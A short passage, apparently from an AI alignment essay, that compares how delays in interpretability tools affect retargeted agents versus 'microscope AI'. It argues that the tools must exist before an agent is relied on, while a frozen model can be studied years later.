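A delay in developing interpretability tools would also be worse for retargeting than for microscope AI. Developers need the tools before they rely on the agent, because a tool that arrives three years later can't undo what the agent has already done. A microscope model's weights don't change after training, so researchers could store a protein model trained today and learn more from it in ten years, when they have better tools.
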